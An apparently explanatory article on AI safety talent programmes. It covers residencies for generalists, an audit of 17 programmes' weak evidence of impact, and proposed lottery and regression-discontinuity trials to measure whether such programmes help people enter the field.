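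Gen Stream, a London pilot for early-career generalists, is one attempt to offer an option outside the United States. The review of rejection letters came out of it, so at least one participant has finished work that strangers can read. Gen Stream warns applicants that a cohort may not run if too few suitable people apply.

The Generator Residency is a more expensive attempt to let generalists prove themselves. Kairos and Constellation scheduled the first one for 15 June to 28 August 2026 in Berkeley, and offered residents $6,000 a month plus housing and travel. Residents were to spend the first few weeks refining their ideas and meeting people in the field, then carry out a project with a mentor and a budget.

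*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the results. One resident interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety about their difficulties and turned the answers into a training course. Another worked as chief of staff to someone starting an organisation, and a third built the main software for Talent Commons. Two organised a free three-day workshop for experienced professionals. Employers can inspect most of this work, and several residents did it alongside people who could later recommend them.

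Kairos and Constellation hoped to place most job-seeking residents within 12 months, by August 2027. No placement figures have appeared yet. The residents' stipends alone came to about $400,000, enough to pay for about 1,350 tasks at $300 each, although experts would need some 2,000 hours to read them. Ochotnicka welcomed the residency but pointed out that many people with decades of experience can't move to California for 6 to 12 weeks.

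### The case for leaving the path hard

A hard, informal path requires very little from fieldbuilders. It selects people who find problems for themselves, write to strangers and keep going without instructions, which are qualities small organisations need. Some of Kairos's experience supports this. Kairos estimates that the most promising people in its programmes now start making a difference within five to nine months, down from an earlier estimate of one to three years. Some of them leave university or well-paid jobs to do it.

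Making entry easier also brings in more people to assess. Kairos reports that many of the extra applications to its programmes seem weaker, and that the number of strong ones has grown more slowly than the total.

But people with savings find it easier to leave a well-paid job. Suppose there are 100 capable outsiders, of whom 40 can afford six months without pay and 60 can't, and half of each group are persistent enough to get through an informal path. Twenty people succeed, and all of them turn out to be good, so the path appears to work. The 30 people who were just as persistent but couldn't afford to try never appear in anyone's records. A paid task would still test initiative, because people have to find it, do it well and finish on time, but it would exclude fewer of those 30.

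### Do talent programmes work?

In 2026, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 of the field's talent programmes, including MATS, SPAR and BlueDot's courses. None had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who did not take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results, and only one gave the full cost per outcome. By the specialist's count, at least $70 million had gone into such programmes.

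Many programmes report how many of their alumni found jobs, but a job adds someone to the field only if that person would not have got there anyway and the employer would not have hired someone equally good. In a MATS alumni survey with a 46 percent response rate, 78 percent said their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without the programme. However, 30 percent said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have entered the field anyway.

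In what it calls a "shallow retrospective", Kairos identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes, and it believes a large fraction of these moves were mostly due to its work. Coefficient Giving, which has committed $50 million to Kairos over two years, ran a broader survey in 2023 of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Of these, 60 percent named something it funded among the four main influences on their careers. The survey largely missed people who attended the same programmes and then did something else, so it can't show how often the programmes change a career.

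In reply to the audit, one of MATS's leaders said that MATS mainly tries to speed up strong people's careers and doesn't claim to have caused every job its alumni get. Someone who worked with ML4Good argued that the three best participants in a group often matter more than all the rest, so a study of borderline applicants would miss most of the benefit. The specialist answered that the best participants are also the most likely to have succeeded without help. Another commenter pointed out that programmes save employers the work of finding good people, which is useful even if the same people would eventually have found jobs.

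These replies show that the programmes could be valuable in ways a placement rate doesn't measure, but not that they are. Most of the 17 already have the application scores needed for a first check.

### A trial at the admission threshold

The specialist proposes comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed, using public information to see who is working full time in AI safety 18 months later. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. It uses existing records, so no programme has to change whom it admits. But few people score close to any one programme's threshold, so several programmes would have to pool their data and work out how to handle applicants' consent.

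A lottery among borderline applicants would give a clearer answer. Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, studied a compromise in which an organiser admits the top applicants, rejects the bottom ones and draws lots for those in the middle. In their simplest model, half of all applicants get a place. If a share Δ of the applicants enter the draw, the estimate is more efficient than with a strict threshold by a factor of

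1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²).

With the same number of applicants, a draw is 2.3 times as informative as a strict threshold if half of them enter it, and 4 times as informative if everyone does. A full lottery with 250 people would therefore be as informative as a strict threshold with 1,000. Selective fellowships would gain less, because they admit far fewer than half of their applicants. When Owen and Varian confined the draw to the second-highest tenth of applicants, the variance of the main estimate was about 60 percent of the variance under a strict threshold.

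Suppose six fellowship cohorts each have 1,000 applicants and 100 places. Each cohort admits its top 50 applicants and fills the other 50 places by lottery from the next 100. Across all six cohorts, 300 people win a place by lottery and 300 don't. If 50 percent of the lottery winners and 30 percent of those who lost are working in AI safety 18 months later, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about eight points. With one cohort, the margin would be about 19 points.

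A lottery turns away some people with slightly higher scores, but such small differences may mean little near the threshold. The audit cites a senior researcher's reassessment of 60 junior researchers. Their ratings hardly changed on average, but the individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two who did best had originally been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

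MATS's leader raised a more practical objection. Mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and MATS can't make them accept someone chosen by lot. A cheaper trial would avoid this problem. A programme could randomly offer half of the borderline applicants it was about to reject a $300 task and a written assessment they could send to employers. The rest would receive the usual rejection letter. This would test whether assessed work helps unknown people get hired, and nobody would lose a place.

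The trial would have to be large. Suppose 10 percent of the people who received only the letter found paid AI safety work within a year, and the task raised this to 15 percent, an increase similar to the one from the Johannesburg certificates. The programme would need about 680 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The tasks would cost about $205,000, and reading them, at 90 minutes each, would take more than 1,000 hours. With only 100 people in each group, the programme could reliably detect only a rise to about 25 percent or more. It could also count replies and interviews, though, which are more common than jobs.

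Applicants should know before they apply that a draw will decide who receives the task. The organisers should publish beforehand which jobs will count, and the person who checks the outcomes shouldn't know who received the task. The organisers should also ask employers whom they would otherwise have hired. One commenter suggested that people who lose a lottery for a fellowship place could receive a certificate saying that they had qualified. That would be fairer to them, but the certificate might also help them find work, which would make the fellowship's effect look smaller.
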